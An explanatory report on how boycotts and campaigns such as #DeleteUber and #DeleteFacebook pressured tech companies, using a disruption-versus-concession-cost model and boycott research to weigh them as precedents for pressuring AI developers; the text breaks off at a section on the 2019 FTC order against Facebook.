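# Campaigns against large technology platforms as precedents for pressuring AI developers

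## How outside pressure can change a technology company

Between 2017 and 2022, users, advertisers, employees, outside experts and regulators tried to change the conduct of Uber, Facebook, YouTube, Google and Apple. Some of these campaigns ended a contract or stopped a product, while others produced little beyond months of bad press. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners used the same methods against frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. What the earlier campaigns achieved, and whether they are a guide to how an AI developer would respond, depends largely on whose money and cooperation a company needs.

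### Whom a company depends on

Facebook and YouTube are free for most users and make their money by selling advertisers access to those users' attention. A person who closes an account therefore takes away very little revenue, while a large advertiser can withdraw millions of dollars in a day. Uber keeps a share of each fare, so a rider who deletes the app stops bringing in money immediately. Apple earns most of its money from people who buy its devices. Google earns most of its money from advertising but also sells computing services to businesses and governments. AI developers sell subscriptions to individuals and access to their models to companies and public agencies, so several kinds of paying customer could threaten to leave them.

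A company depends on engineers and regulators as well as paying customers. Skilled engineers are hard to replace and can refuse to work on a project. Regulators can fine a company or forbid a practice. Campaigners may be able to influence a company through each of these groups, though not equally well.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that is failing them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Deleting an app or resigning from an engineering job is exit, while signing a petition or an open letter is voice. Managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the people complaining might leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because those who care most are often the first to leave, and the customers or staff who remain complain less.

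Switching costs, which are what users or customers lose by moving to a rival product, make it harder to leave a technology company. A user may lose stored photos, and a business may spend weeks rebuilding its software around another supplier. An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research argues that a boycott's success depends mainly on how much time, money or quality people give up by moving to the nearest substitute. This is an economist's argument rather than a statistical finding, but it fits the fact that changing taxi apps is easier than changing social networks.

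The other obstacle is the network effect, which makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Someone who quits Facebook on their own loses touch with friends who stay, so a group may remain on the service even if most of its members would happily leave together. Ride-hailing has a network effect too, since more riders attract more drivers, but a rider in a city with two busy services loses little by switching. A chatbot works about as well for someone whose friends all use a different one.

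### Disruption cost and concession cost

The groups a company relies on can hurt it, but whether it gives in also depends on what campaigners want. The political scientist Joseph Luders included this factor in a model he developed in a 2006 article on how businesses in the American South responded to civil rights protest, and he extended the model to governments in a 2010 book. He wanted to explain why the same movement, using the same tactics, won concessions from some targets and not from others.

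Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* sets out a model in which the target of a campaign weighs two costs. Disruption cost is the harm the campaign will do if the target refuses, through lost sales, departing staff, a damaged reputation or legal trouble. Concession cost is what the target would lose by granting the demand, including revenue and abandoned plans. In its simplest form, the model predicts that a company concedes when the disruption cost exceeds the concession cost. Managers estimate both costs in advance, so a company can concede out of fear of a campaign that would never really have hurt it, or refuse because executives expect a damaging campaign to fizzle out.

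Luders sorted targets by whether each cost is low or high, which gives four predicted responses.

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: grants the demand | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

A company's response to a campaign depends heavily on what the campaign demands, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a software company faces a campaign by customers and staff. If it refuses, it expects to lose $40 million in profit from cancelled subscriptions and spend $20 million replacing engineers who quit, a disruption cost of $60 million. The campaigners want it to drop a government contract worth $15 million in profit, along with follow-on work worth perhaps $25 million, a concession cost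 of $40 million. The company drops the contract because conceding costs less than refusing.

Now suppose that the same people push just as hard for the company to stop using personal data to target advertisements, which would cost it $2 billion. The company refuses, because the campaign would have to grow more than thirtyfold before giving in became less expensive than resisting. If it did grow that large, both choices would cost the company enormous sums, and the outcome would be hard to predict. The company would probably offer an audit or a new settings page and see whether the anger passed.

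How long executives expect losses to last also matters. In the government contract example, if they think half the lost subscription profit will return within weeks, their estimate of the disruption cost falls to $40 million. That equals the concession cost, so they no longer have a financial reason to concede.

Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should include ideology and emotion alongside material losses. They applied it to Northern Ireland in 1968, where the Minister of Home Affairs, William Craig, faced mounting civil rights demonstrations on one side and threats from loyalist supporters on the other. With both costs high, the model predicts that Craig would vacillate, but he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post and opposed the movement for years afterwards. Their conclusion also applies to technology companies, some of which answer to a founder with firm views and, in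 Facebook's case, a majority of the votes. Ideology can help campaigners too, since an executive who half agrees with them may give in sooner than one would expect from the financial losses alone.

Companies rarely publish either cost. Inferring a high disruption cost from the fact that a company gave in is circular and makes the model impossible to refute. The estimates have to come from other evidence, such as sales, share prices, resignations or internal messages, and even then they are rough.

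### What studies of boycotts found

Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, studied what makes companies concede to boycotts. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) covers boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. King expected boycotts to work indirectly, through press coverage that conveyed the threat to the company, and he expected companies to concede more readily after a recent fall in sales or reputation. Heavy media attention made concessions more likely, and a prior decline in reputation strengthened that effect. A prior decline in sales made no statistically significant difference, according to a summary from King's business school in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

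According to the same summary, 53 of 144 firms, or about 37%, conceded. Scholars Strategy Network's profile of the researcher, *Brayden King*, gives 25% for the same paper, and neither page explains the gap. A later study covered by Kellogg Insight, the business school's magazine, counted 210 boycotts and found that about 22% led the company to concede. A fair reading is that between a fifth and two-fifths of boycotts prominent enough to enter the samples won concessions. King's data left out boycotts that no newspaper covered, so the rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

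In a follow-up article, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) distinguished market disruption, which interferes with a company's income and other resources, from mediated disruption, which harms its image through the press. The data covered 133 boycotts, and the main analysis used 177 boycotted companies. King measured market disruption as the difference between a company's actual and expected share returns on the day the boycott was announced and the day after. He based the expected return on how the company's shares had moved with the wider market over the 239 days before the boycott.

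*Boycotts and the bottom line* (Kellogg School, 2011) found that share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott announcement, and by 0.7% for each further day of national coverage. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.5% fall is a $500 million paper loss to shareholders, but it takes no cash out of the business.

These results are mixed for large technology companies, which are both very large and very rich. Bigger firms suffered larger share-price falls and drew more coverage, but firms with spare cash and little debt were better able to absorb the shock. Admired firms held up well at first but then attracted 4.4 times as much press coverage as unranked firms, according to the Kellogg School. Campaigners' tactics mainly affected publicity. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage but not a larger initial fall in the share price.

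Some campaigners don't expect to reduce sales. When the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, organised a boycott of Heinz's Star-Kist tuna over the killing of dolphins, its director said openly that the aim was to associate the killing with a company that sold itself as healthy and caring. In remarks reported by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King likewise said that boycotts rarely hurt revenue and that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who take part. There are exceptions, and Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites a $50 million fall in sales at the clothing maker Fruit of the Loom during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras.

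These studies support only part of the argument about technology companies. In King's 2011 data, religious grievances prompted 23% of the boycotts and racial discrimination another 13%, and the period studied ended before most campaigns against online platforms began. King has also suggested that companies now facing activists from both political sides might do better to wait a boycott out. If executives have taken that advice, the older concession rates overstate how often companies give in today.

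### Three tests of success

Campaigners and companies both have reasons to announce a victory, so judging each case requires checking whether the company met the demand, whether the campaign caused it to do so, and whether the change lasted.

Companies often respond to pressure by doing something other than what campaigners asked for. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts and found that the targets increased their publicity about good works, such as charity or environmental projects, after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott received more media attention. So media attention makes concessions more likely but also increases these substitutes for them. After two months of a boycott over the television programmes it sponsored, Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values on television. The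 advertisements cost the company money and showed that it felt the pressure, but they were not a change in sponsorship. Soule distinguishes concrete concessions from symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures, which would put a cancelled contract in a different category from an apology.

It is often hard to show that a campaign caused a company to change. In 2001, Toyota withdrew an advertisement so soon after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson's organisation began a boycott over it that it is difficult to think of another explanation. Usually, though, several pressures arrive together. In Northern Ireland, television pictures of police beating marchers in October 1968 stirred opinion in Britain, the British government pressed the government in Belfast to act, and reforms followed in November. The marchers mattered partly because they prompted a more powerful body to intervene. Turner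 and De Fazio could trace those steps in cabinet papers. Technology companies keep their minutes private, so outsiders have to work from leaks, court filings, public statements and the order of events. It is fair to ask in each case what the company would have done anyway.

The two costs give a reason to doubt that a concession will last. A company that gives up a profitable activity keeps losing that profit every year, while the disruption cost drops once the campaign ends. Unless someone can renew the pressure, the company gains by quietly reversing the concession. A legal order changes this because the penalty for reversal remains after the campaign ends. The boycott studies offer little evidence on whether concessions last. King's 2011 data, for instance, include press coverage of each boycott for no more than six months, and some of the technology companies took years to change course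 again.

In January 2017, riders abandoned Uber under the hashtag #DeleteUber after the company appeared to profit from a taxi drivers' protest against President Trump's travel ban. #DeleteFacebook followed in March 2018, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection regulator, investigated the scandal and secured an order against Facebook in 2019. Advertisers also applied pressure. Some left YouTube in 2017 after finding their ads beside extremist videos, and more than a thousand advertisers paused their spending on Facebook in the summer of 2020 over hate speech.

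In 2018, Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Later that year, thousands of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The walkout began a series of staff protests that has extended to Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon. Security experts and privacy advocates opposed Apple's 2021 plan to scan users' photos for images of child sexual abuse. In 2026, ChatGPT users boycotted the product over OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

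## What #DeleteUber did to Uber and Lyft

#DeleteUber drove hundreds of thousands of riders away from Uber within days, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, gave up a seat on a presidential advisory council in the same week. Uber's American sales had recovered by March 2017. Its share of the market kept falling, and most of the gain went to Lyft, its main rival.

### From the airport strike to Kalanick's exit

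On Friday 27 January 2017, President Trump signed an order temporarily barring entry to the United States for people from seven majority-Muslim countries. Thousands protested at John F. Kennedy airport in New York the next day, and a union of taxi drivers stopped work there for an hour in support. Uber's drivers kept picking up passengers. The company later tweeted that it had turned off the airport's surge pricing, which raises fares when riders outnumber available cars.

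Turning off surge pricing makes rides cheaper, so the tweet was weak evidence of profiteering, but many people took it as an attempt to win business from striking taxi drivers. According to Slate's *The Uber Boycott and Lyft’s ACLU Donation Herald a New Era* (2017), the journalist Dan O'Sullivan had started the hashtag because Uber had broken the strike, not because of the tweet. People then also objected to Kalanick's place on Trump's business advisory council, which he defended as "a seat at the table" in an email to staff that night. On Sunday he called the ban "wrong and unjust", and Uber set aside $3 million for the legal costs and lost earnings of drivers affected by it.

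Lyft announced the same day that it would give $1 million over four years to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawsuit had just won a temporary halt to the ban. The donation gave angry Uber riders an alternative, although Lyft had also kept serving the airport during the strike and was equally open to the original charge of strikebreaking. Lyft's investors included two Trump allies, Carl Icahn and Peter Thiel.

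That Sunday, Lyft had more iPhone downloads in the United States than Uber for the first time, according to *Lyft Beats Uber in App Store Downloads for the First Time* (Gajanan, 2017). Lyft's app rose from 39th place among free iPhone apps on Saturday to fourth by Monday evening. On Tuesday, Uber employees confronted Kalanick at a company meeting. On Thursday 2 February he left the council, a day before he was due to attend one of its meetings.

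### Why leaving was easy

Riders could replace Uber in about a minute. In *5 Reasons Why #DeleteUber ‘Worked’*, a commentary for a Harvard student journal, Kiernan argued that Lyft was almost a perfect substitute and that deleting an app is a single act. Most boycotts ask people to go without something week after week, and some people tire, but riders who installed Lyft had nothing further to give up.

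Uber also could not easily ignore the people leaving. Its riders tended to be young, urban and liberal, so Kalanick risked little by distancing himself from Trump. The company was growing fast but still losing money, and it needed rising user numbers to convince investors that it would eventually succeed. Kiernan warned activists not to expect such quick results everywhere, and the warning soon proved relevant to Facebook, whose users had no equivalent service to move to.

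Lyft expanded into many new markets during 2017, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, so some riders who disliked Uber in January couldn't switch to Lyft until later in the year. Part of Lyft's growth in 2017 therefore came from operating in more places.

### How many riders left

The best-known figure is 200,000 deleted accounts, which the *New York Times* reported in the first week. *Fortune* compared this with Uber's roughly 40 million monthly users worldwide and calculated a share of 0.5%, or less if some of the deleted accounts were inactive. That comparison understates the boycott, because the anger was mostly American. The United States accounted for about a quarter of Uber's trips at the end of 2018. If it had a similar share of users two years earlier, 200,000 accounts would be about 2% of American users. The true proportion was probably somewhat lower, since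 Uber expanded abroad during those two years and Americans would have made up more of its users at the start.

The count of deleted accounts also misses people who only removed the app from their phones, because that leaves the account open. Uproxx's *#DeleteUber Inspired 500,000 People To Delete The App In One Week* gave a much higher number a few weeks later.

In the prospectus for its 2019 stock market listing, Uber (2019) told investors that hundreds of thousands of consumers stopped using its service within days of the campaign. This is better evidence than either press figure because it comes from the company that held the data and counts people who stopped riding, whether or not they closed an account. However, "hundreds of thousands" could mean 200,000 or 500,000, and Uber didn't tell investors how many of those people came back.

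Second Measure, a research firm that analyses anonymised card purchases, found that Uber's American sales dropped sharply in January and February 2017 and had returned to their previous level by March. Some of the drop may have been seasonal, since Uber usually earns more in the last quarter, when holidays and business travel raise demand. But a seasonal lull should have reduced Lyft's sales too, and Edison Trends' *#DeleteUber Market Impacts*, which used a panel of electronic receipts, found that Lyft's volume rose in the days after the travel ban while Uber's fell. Uber's volume had begun to recover by the time the firm published its analysis.

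### How Uber lost share while its sales grew

Uber's sales recovered, but its position relative to Lyft did not. Second Measure put Uber's share of American ride-hailing sales at 83% in September 2016 and 73% a year later. The proportion of riders who used only Lyft rose from about 13% in December 2016 to nearly 17% in March 2017 and 19% that September. The rise by March looks too large for 200,000 closed accounts alone to explain. Either many people left Uber without closing their accounts, or Lyft was also signing up people new to ride-hailing.

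Uber's sales grew even as it lost market share to Lyft, because Americans were spending more on both services. Between March and September 2017, Uber's sales grew by 15% and Lyft's by 33%. Uber had 73% of the market in September, so these growth rates imply that it had about 76% in March. The table shows how each $100 that riders spent on the two services in March had grown by September.

| | March 2017 | September 2017 | Change |
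|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on Uber | $76 | $87 | +15% |
| Spent on Lyft | $24 | $32 | +33% |
| Total | $100 | $119 | +19% |
| Uber's share | 76% | 73% | −3 points |

Uber took in $11 more and Lyft $8 more, but Uber's share fell because it started from a much larger base. The same thing happened in the 2026 ChatGPT boycott. In such cases, a company can cite its growth and its critics can cite its falling share, so they reach opposite conclusions from accurate figures.

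Uber lost growth it might otherwise have had. If it had kept 83% of the market in September 2017, and riders had spent the same amount overall, its American sales that month would have been about 14% higher. That is a serious loss for a company trying to impress investors, but it was easy to overlook because Uber's total sales were rising very quickly. Its worldwide bookings, meaning everything customers paid for rides, meals and freight, rose from $19.2 billion in 2016 to $34.4 billion in 2017.

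Uber told investors in 2019 that well-funded rivals had used its bad publicity in 2017 to improve their position, and that these rivals' discounts were putting pressure on its profit margins. Lyft's bookings rose from $1.9 billion in 2016 to $4.6 billion in 2017, according to the Associated Press (2019).

Estimates of Lyft's market share varied. TXN Solutions estimated that it grew from about 17% to 26% during 2017, close to Second Measure's result, while Lyft put its own share at 33%. In 2018 Lyft claimed 35%, up from 20% eighteen months earlier, but Second Measure put it at 27% that March, and Certify at only 19%. Different data sources explain some of the gap. PYMNTS reported that Lyft's 2018 figure came from emailed receipts, whereas the outside estimates usually came from card payments. Lyft probably gained roughly 10 to 15 percentage points over the period, but its exact share at any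 one time is much less certain.

### Why a single switch can last

Lyft kept what it had gained. Second Measure still put its share at about 28.9% in January 2019, according to FreightWaves' *Lyft the first unicorn to file an IPO in 2019* (2019). This is a little surprising, because riders could switch back to Uber as easily as they had left, and most people's anger about an airport strike must have faded well before then.

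Research on how people use the two apps offers an explanation. For *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025) collected simultaneous Uber and Lyft quotes for 2,238 trips in New York City over a week in February 2025. The two prices differed by about $3.50 on average, or 14% of the fare, and neither company was consistently cheaper. Checking both apps would have saved a rider an average of $1.60 to $1.90 a trip.

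Using records from about 4,000 phones in the autumn of 2023, Fossett and colleagues found that on days when someone opened Uber or Lyft, they opened both only 16.1% of the time. If a rider's time is worth $28.80 an hour and a price check takes a minute, checking the second app takes 48 cents' worth of time, and the economists' model predicts that riders would do it about 97% of the time. To match the observed behavior, riders would have to value their time at $209 an hour or need more than seven minutes to get a quote.

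Most people seem to open the app they are used to. That habit protected Uber at first, and 71% of ride-hailing customers still used only Uber in September 2017, after eight months of scandal. But #DeleteUber gave some riders a reason to switch, and once they had Lyft on their phones, the same habit helped Lyft keep them even if their anger faded. Second Measure's figures fit this account, since only about 10% of customers used both services, and that proportion barely changed during the year.

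This remains an inference. Fossett and colleagues studied prices several years after the boycott, and their phone records show which apps people opened but not which rides they booked. Second Measure's published totals don't track individual riders, so some of the people who left in January could have returned to Uber while newcomers chose Lyft, and the totals would look the same.

### How much of the decline the boycott caused

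No published study appears to isolate the effect of #DeleteUber on either company, so the case for a causal link rests mainly on timing. Uber's market share was already falling before the boycott. It was 91% at the start of 2014, according to Second Measure figures in a news report reposted by Low (2017), so it lost about three points a year before the boycott and ten points in the year that included it. The steepest fall came in the week of 30 January 2017, when the campaign was at its height. Uber's other scandals of that year had not yet broken, so that week's fall is hard to attribute to anything else.

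The boycott's effect over the rest of 2017 is much harder to isolate. In February, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company, and #DeleteUber trended again (Marinova, 2017, *#DeleteUber Is Trending Again After Sexual Harassment Claims*). Waymo, Google's self-driving car spinoff, sued Uber for trade secret theft. The Justice Department investigated software that Uber had allegedly used to deceive taxi regulators. Meanwhile, Lyft was opening in new cities and running advertisements about making the right choices. Uber blamed "adverse publicity events" for its weaker position in the United States and Canada in 2017, but did not separate the boycott's effect from that of later events.

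TXN's chief executive told KQED that Lyft made especially large gains in liberal cities such as San Francisco and in university towns such as Ann Arbor. This pattern suggests that politics drove people's choices, but it doesn't distinguish anger over the travel ban from anger over sexual harassment. The boycott probably caused most of the sudden fall in late January and an unknown part of the ten-point decline over the year.

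### What made Kalanick leave the council

Riders were only one of the groups pressing Kalanick to leave the council. A Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor, *Uber CEO quits Trump's business advisory group*, reported that he left amid pressure from activists and employees, and that the critics included Uber drivers, many of them immigrants. Some of this pressure began before the hashtag. Protesters had blocked Uber's headquarters on Inauguration Day, eight days before the airport strike. Business Insider's *Over 200,000 people deleted Uber after drivers went to JFK airport* also described a leaked email in which the company's chief technology officer said he would never accept Trump as his leader. DW's *Uber CEO quits Trump team* (2017) attributed the decision to criticism from staff and didn't mention riders in its opening.

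On the day Kalanick quit the council, the heads of General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, IBM and Walmart, who were also members, still planned to attend its meeting the next day. The travel ban alone, then, wasn't enough to make executives leave. Uber faced revolts by both customers and staff in the same week, and the staff revolt was partly a response to the customer revolt, since employees confronted Kalanick after the weekend's deletions. Nobody outside the company can say which influenced his decision more. Kalanick had publicly defended his seat as recently as Saturday, which suggests that the events of that week changed his mind.

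He also had very little to lose by leaving. The seat brought in no revenue, and giving it up changed nothing about how Uber ran its business, so the concession cost in Luders's model was close to zero. Riders who deleted the app over Uber's treatment of its drivers, another common reason, got much less. The $3 million fund helped only drivers affected by the ban and did not change pay or employment terms. Uber also did not promise to stop working during future taxi strikes, although the hashtag had started as a complaint about its working during one.

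The riders Uber lost in January are a poor explanation for Kalanick's resignation as chief executive in June 2017, though people sometimes credit the boycott with that too. By then, Uber's American sales had been back at their old level for about three months. He resigned after Fowler's account, the Waymo lawsuit, a run of executive departures and a video of him losing his temper. The January campaign may have left Uber with less goodwill when those troubles arrived.

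## Why #DeleteFacebook barely reduced Facebook's user numbers

#DeleteFacebook began in March 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Many users took breaks or posted less, but the company's daily user count in the United States and Canada hardly moved. It stood at 184 million at the end of 2017 and 186 million a year later. Unlike riders who switched to Lyft, people who left Facebook had to leave their friends behind.

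### What Cambridge Analytica obtained

In 2014, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan created a Facebook personality quiz app. According to *Performing Platform Governance*, 270,000 people installed it, and by accepting its terms they gave it access to data about their Facebook friends, who had not consented. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, used the data to train algorithms for targeting individual users with political messages.

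The first reports put the number of people affected at 50 million. On 4 April 2018, Facebook said it could be as high as 87 million, about 70.5 million of them in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. In a call with reporters that day, published as Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook had no logs showing when the app had collected each person's list of friends, so the company assumed the app had collected each list when it was at its longest. That works out to roughly 320 people per installation, and Zuckerberg said the true total could well be lower. Cambridge Analytica said it had licensed data on no more than 30 million people and had used none of it in the 2016 election, according to TechYes.

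Facebook had learned of the transfer in 2015. It banned Kogan's app then but did not suspend Cambridge Analytica until 16 March 2018, just before newspapers published the story.

### A hashtag with no demand

#DeleteFacebook spread on Twitter, with support from the singer Cher, the actor Jim Carrey and Brian Acton, a co-founder of the messaging service WhatsApp, according to Complex. Acton's support was awkward for Facebook, which had bought WhatsApp from him and his partner.

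Nobody appears to have organised the campaign or set out what Facebook would have to do to end it. When the hashtag trended again in October 2019, in 54,000 tweets, the complaint was about Zuckerberg's dinners with conservatives (Gandhi, 2019, *The call to #DeleteFacebook returns after Zuckerberg dines with conservatives*). Angry Uber riders could ask Kalanick to leave Trump's council. Because #DeleteFacebook had no similar demand, Facebook had no obvious concession to offer, and it's impossible to say whether the campaign won.

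### What surveys and usage records measured

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 4,894 American adults from late May to mid-June 2018. Its report, *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018), shows what looks like a mass retreat from Facebook. In the previous twelve months, 42% of Facebook users had stopped checking the site for several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. Among users under 30, 44% had deleted it.

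Facebook's own records look very different. The company reported these daily user numbers for the United States and Canada in its investor slides (Facebook, 2019).

| Quarter | Daily users (millions) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | 185 |
| October–December 2017 | 184 |
| January–March 2018 | 185 |
| April–June 2018 | 185 |
| July–September 2018 | 185 |
| October–December 2018 | 186 |

Facebook's daily users worldwide rose from 1.40 billion to 1.52 billion during 2018. Much of that growth came from India, Indonesia and the Philippines (Fortune, 2019). The campaign was strongest in the United States, so the North American figures are a better test of its effect.

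*Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* (Hern, 2019) reports figures from the analytics firm Mixpanel showing that likes, shares, posts and other actions on Facebook fell by more than 10% in the month after April 2018. They recovered slightly over the summer, then declined again, and by June 2019 were almost 20% below their April 2018 level.

These figures can all be right because they count different things. People who deleted the phone app could still log in through a web browser. Facebook's daily count included anyone who logged in at least once that day, including through its Messenger app. Someone who used to like thirty posts a day and now glances at the site each evening would show up as a steep fall in Mixpanel's data but as no change in Facebook's.

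Breaks also reduce the daily user count by much less than Pew's 42%. If 42% of users each took one three-week break at a random point in the year, only about 2.4% of users would be away on any given day. If people took breaks just as often the year before, the breaks wouldn't change the count from one year to the next. Pew asked about a period that began around June 2017, more than nine months before the scandal broke, and didn't ask why people had stepped away. Some may have been busy or bored with the site.

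Facebook's published user figures were averages for the last month of each quarter, so the first figure after the scandal covered March, half of which had passed before the story appeared, and the next covered June. If people left in April and returned by early June, the figures would miss it. Almost the only evidence for those weeks is Zuckerberg's statement on 4 April that Facebook had seen no "meaningful impact" on usage or advertising. A steady total can also hide departures if new or returning users replace the people who leave.

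Other surveys suggest that some people did leave. Consumer Reports found that one in ten account holders had stopped using Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica news or a later scandal. Edison Research, a polling firm, estimated that Facebook had lost about 15 million American users since 2017, according to Social Media Today, though it surveyed only about 1,500 people and counted from before the scandal. If a tenth of daily users had left for good and nobody had replaced them, the North American count would have fallen by more than 18 million. Most of those who said they had quit were probably occasional users, came back later, or had intended to quit but never did.

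### How much of the decline was due to the scandal

Mixpanel's figures are the strongest evidence that users reacted, but the scandal may not explain most of the fall. The Conversation reported that likes, comments and shares had already dropped by about a third between 2015 and 2016. In early 2018, Facebook also changed its news feed to favour what it called meaningful posts over viral ones, which DIGIT, a technology news site, suggested might account for some of the decline. Mixpanel's baseline month, April 2018, was also when Zuckerberg testified to Congress. If people were posting unusually often about the scandal that month, some of May's fall was a return to normal.

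Young people were already leaving before the scandal. The research firm eMarketer estimated that Facebook lost 2.1 million American users under 25 in 2018, after losing 2.8 million the year before. If the boycott had sped up the departures, the 2018 loss should have been larger.

In Europe, daily users fell from 282 million to 278 million over the two quarters after the scandal. Facebook's finance chief, David Wehner, blamed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect that May. In Facebook's *Follow Up Call Transcript* (2019), he told analysts that the company would have grown in Europe if it had not had to show users new consent screens. Wehner had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, and some people who saw those screens may have refused consent because of Cambridge Analytica. The count returned to 282 million by the end of the year.

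Facebook earned $40.65 billion in 2017 from about 2.2 billion monthly users, or around $18 each. Losing a million average users would have cost it 0.05% of its revenue. An American user was worth several times the average, but the loss of a million American users would still have been small compared with Facebook's 37% revenue growth in 2018.

### Why people stayed

Economists have tried to measure what Facebook is worth to its users by paying them to leave. In *How much is social media worth?*, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) held auctions in which people bid the smallest sum they would accept to deactivate their accounts. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid. Exaggerating could not raise a winner's payment and could lose them the auction, so people had good reason to bid honestly.

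Average bids for a year away from Facebook ranged from $1,139 to $2,076 across the groups, pulled up by a few very high bids. The median bid was $200 among students at a Midwestern university and $100 in a local community sample and an online sample. These medians leave out people who refused to bid or asked for more than $50,000. Counting them as high bidders raises the medians to $600 for the students and $200 for the other two groups, or between about $4 and $12 a week.

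None of these groups was representative of Facebook's users, and the online auction took place in 2015, before the scandal. Still, the typical price is surprisingly low for a service that so few people gave up. But #DeleteFacebook offered users nothing for leaving, and they would have gone without the service week after week. A user quoted by Consumer Reports said she always threatened to delete her account but never did.

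In a smaller auction at a liberal arts college, Corrigan and colleagues found that students who often used Facebook to invite people to events wanted more money than other students to leave it for up to a week. Those who often posted photos wanted less, perhaps because they could post them on Instagram instead. This is consistent with people staying mainly for things that depend on other users, such as neighbourhood groups and guest lists, which one person cannot move to another platform.

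Leaving Facebook also didn't necessarily mean leaving the company, which had owned Instagram since 2012. Young people were abandoning Facebook for Snapchat and Instagram, according to *Why People Don’t Use Facebook Anymore?*, a study of people's motives for quitting. There seems to be no reliable count of how many #DeleteFacebook supporters switched to Instagram, but those who did still saw advertisements sold by Facebook.

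A later experiment compared the price of leaving a platform alone with the price of leaving it together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram in 2023. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked the same question, assuming that the other participants at the student's university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether students would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including their own. They told students that this joint deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up.

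| Who leaves for four weeks | Average for TikTok | Average for Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, when the others have been asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part, as a single decision | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first two rows show the network effect. A TikTok account was worth $16 less to its owner when fewer fellow students were using the app. The last row shows that the average student would pay to have the whole group's accounts switched off. Students often said they kept using the apps for fear of missing out, and that fear goes away if everyone leaves. The second row is still well above zero because a student who wants the app to disappear may also want to be one of the few who keep it.

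These results may not carry over to Facebook in 2018. Its users were older than the college students in the study, and only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation experiment, so people who disliked the apps may be overrepresented. But the difference between leaving alone and leaving together helps explain how someone could sincerely support #DeleteFacebook and still keep their account. The campaign urged people to leave individually. A pledge that took effect only once enough of a person's friends had signed it would have been closer to the joint decision that many of these students preferred.

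### Whether the campaign kept the story alive

If #DeleteFacebook mattered mainly through press coverage, user numbers may be the wrong measure of its effect. King's research on boycotts found that media attention made concessions more likely, and the hashtag gave reporters a simple way to describe public anger. When the *New York Times* asked Zuckerberg about the campaign in March, he said he hadn't seen a "meaningful number of people" act on it but called it "a clear signal that this is a major trust issue", according to Time.

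The campaign also worried investors for a few weeks. Facebook's shares fell by almost 10% in the six days after the company suspended Cambridge Analytica, BloombergQuint reported, though investors also had possible new regulation to worry about. Many users said they would delete their accounts, and nobody outside the company knew how many had. On 25 April, Facebook published its first results since the scandal, with North American users slightly up, and the shares rose by 7% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2018). By mid-July the shares were about 30% above their price on 22 March. The results may have done the campaigners lasting harm, because they gave executives a reason to take the next threat to leave less seriously.

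The story probably didn't need the hashtag to stay in the news. Of the 23 reporters who questioned Zuckerberg on the 4 April call, only one mentioned it. The others had plenty to ask about, including the new figure of 87 million, Russian interference in elections and his coming appearance before Congress. Facebook had also just admitted that outsiders could have used its search tools to collect public information from most of its users' profiles.

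The changes Facebook made that spring aren't evidence that the hashtag worked either. Facebook promised to investigate thousands of apps, restricted the data developers could get from groups and events, and stopped people from finding users by phone number or email address. These measures addressed the way Kogan's app had obtained its data and similar weaknesses, and Facebook would probably have needed them to satisfy lawmakers even if nobody had threatened to leave. It kept the targeted advertising that earned nearly all its money, and Zuckerberg defended that advertising on the same call. He also said Facebook had paused its own audit of Cambridge Analytica because the British data regulator wanted to investigate first.

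## How the Cambridge Analytica scandal led to the 2019 FTC order

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion and accept 20 years of supervision over its handling of personal data. The FTC could demand so much mainly because Facebook had already promised, in a 2012 consent order, not to mislead users about their privacy. A consent order is a settlement that binds a company to stated duties, and breaking one can lead to large fines. Users who deleted their accounts had no comparable leverage over Facebook.

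### The promise Facebook broke

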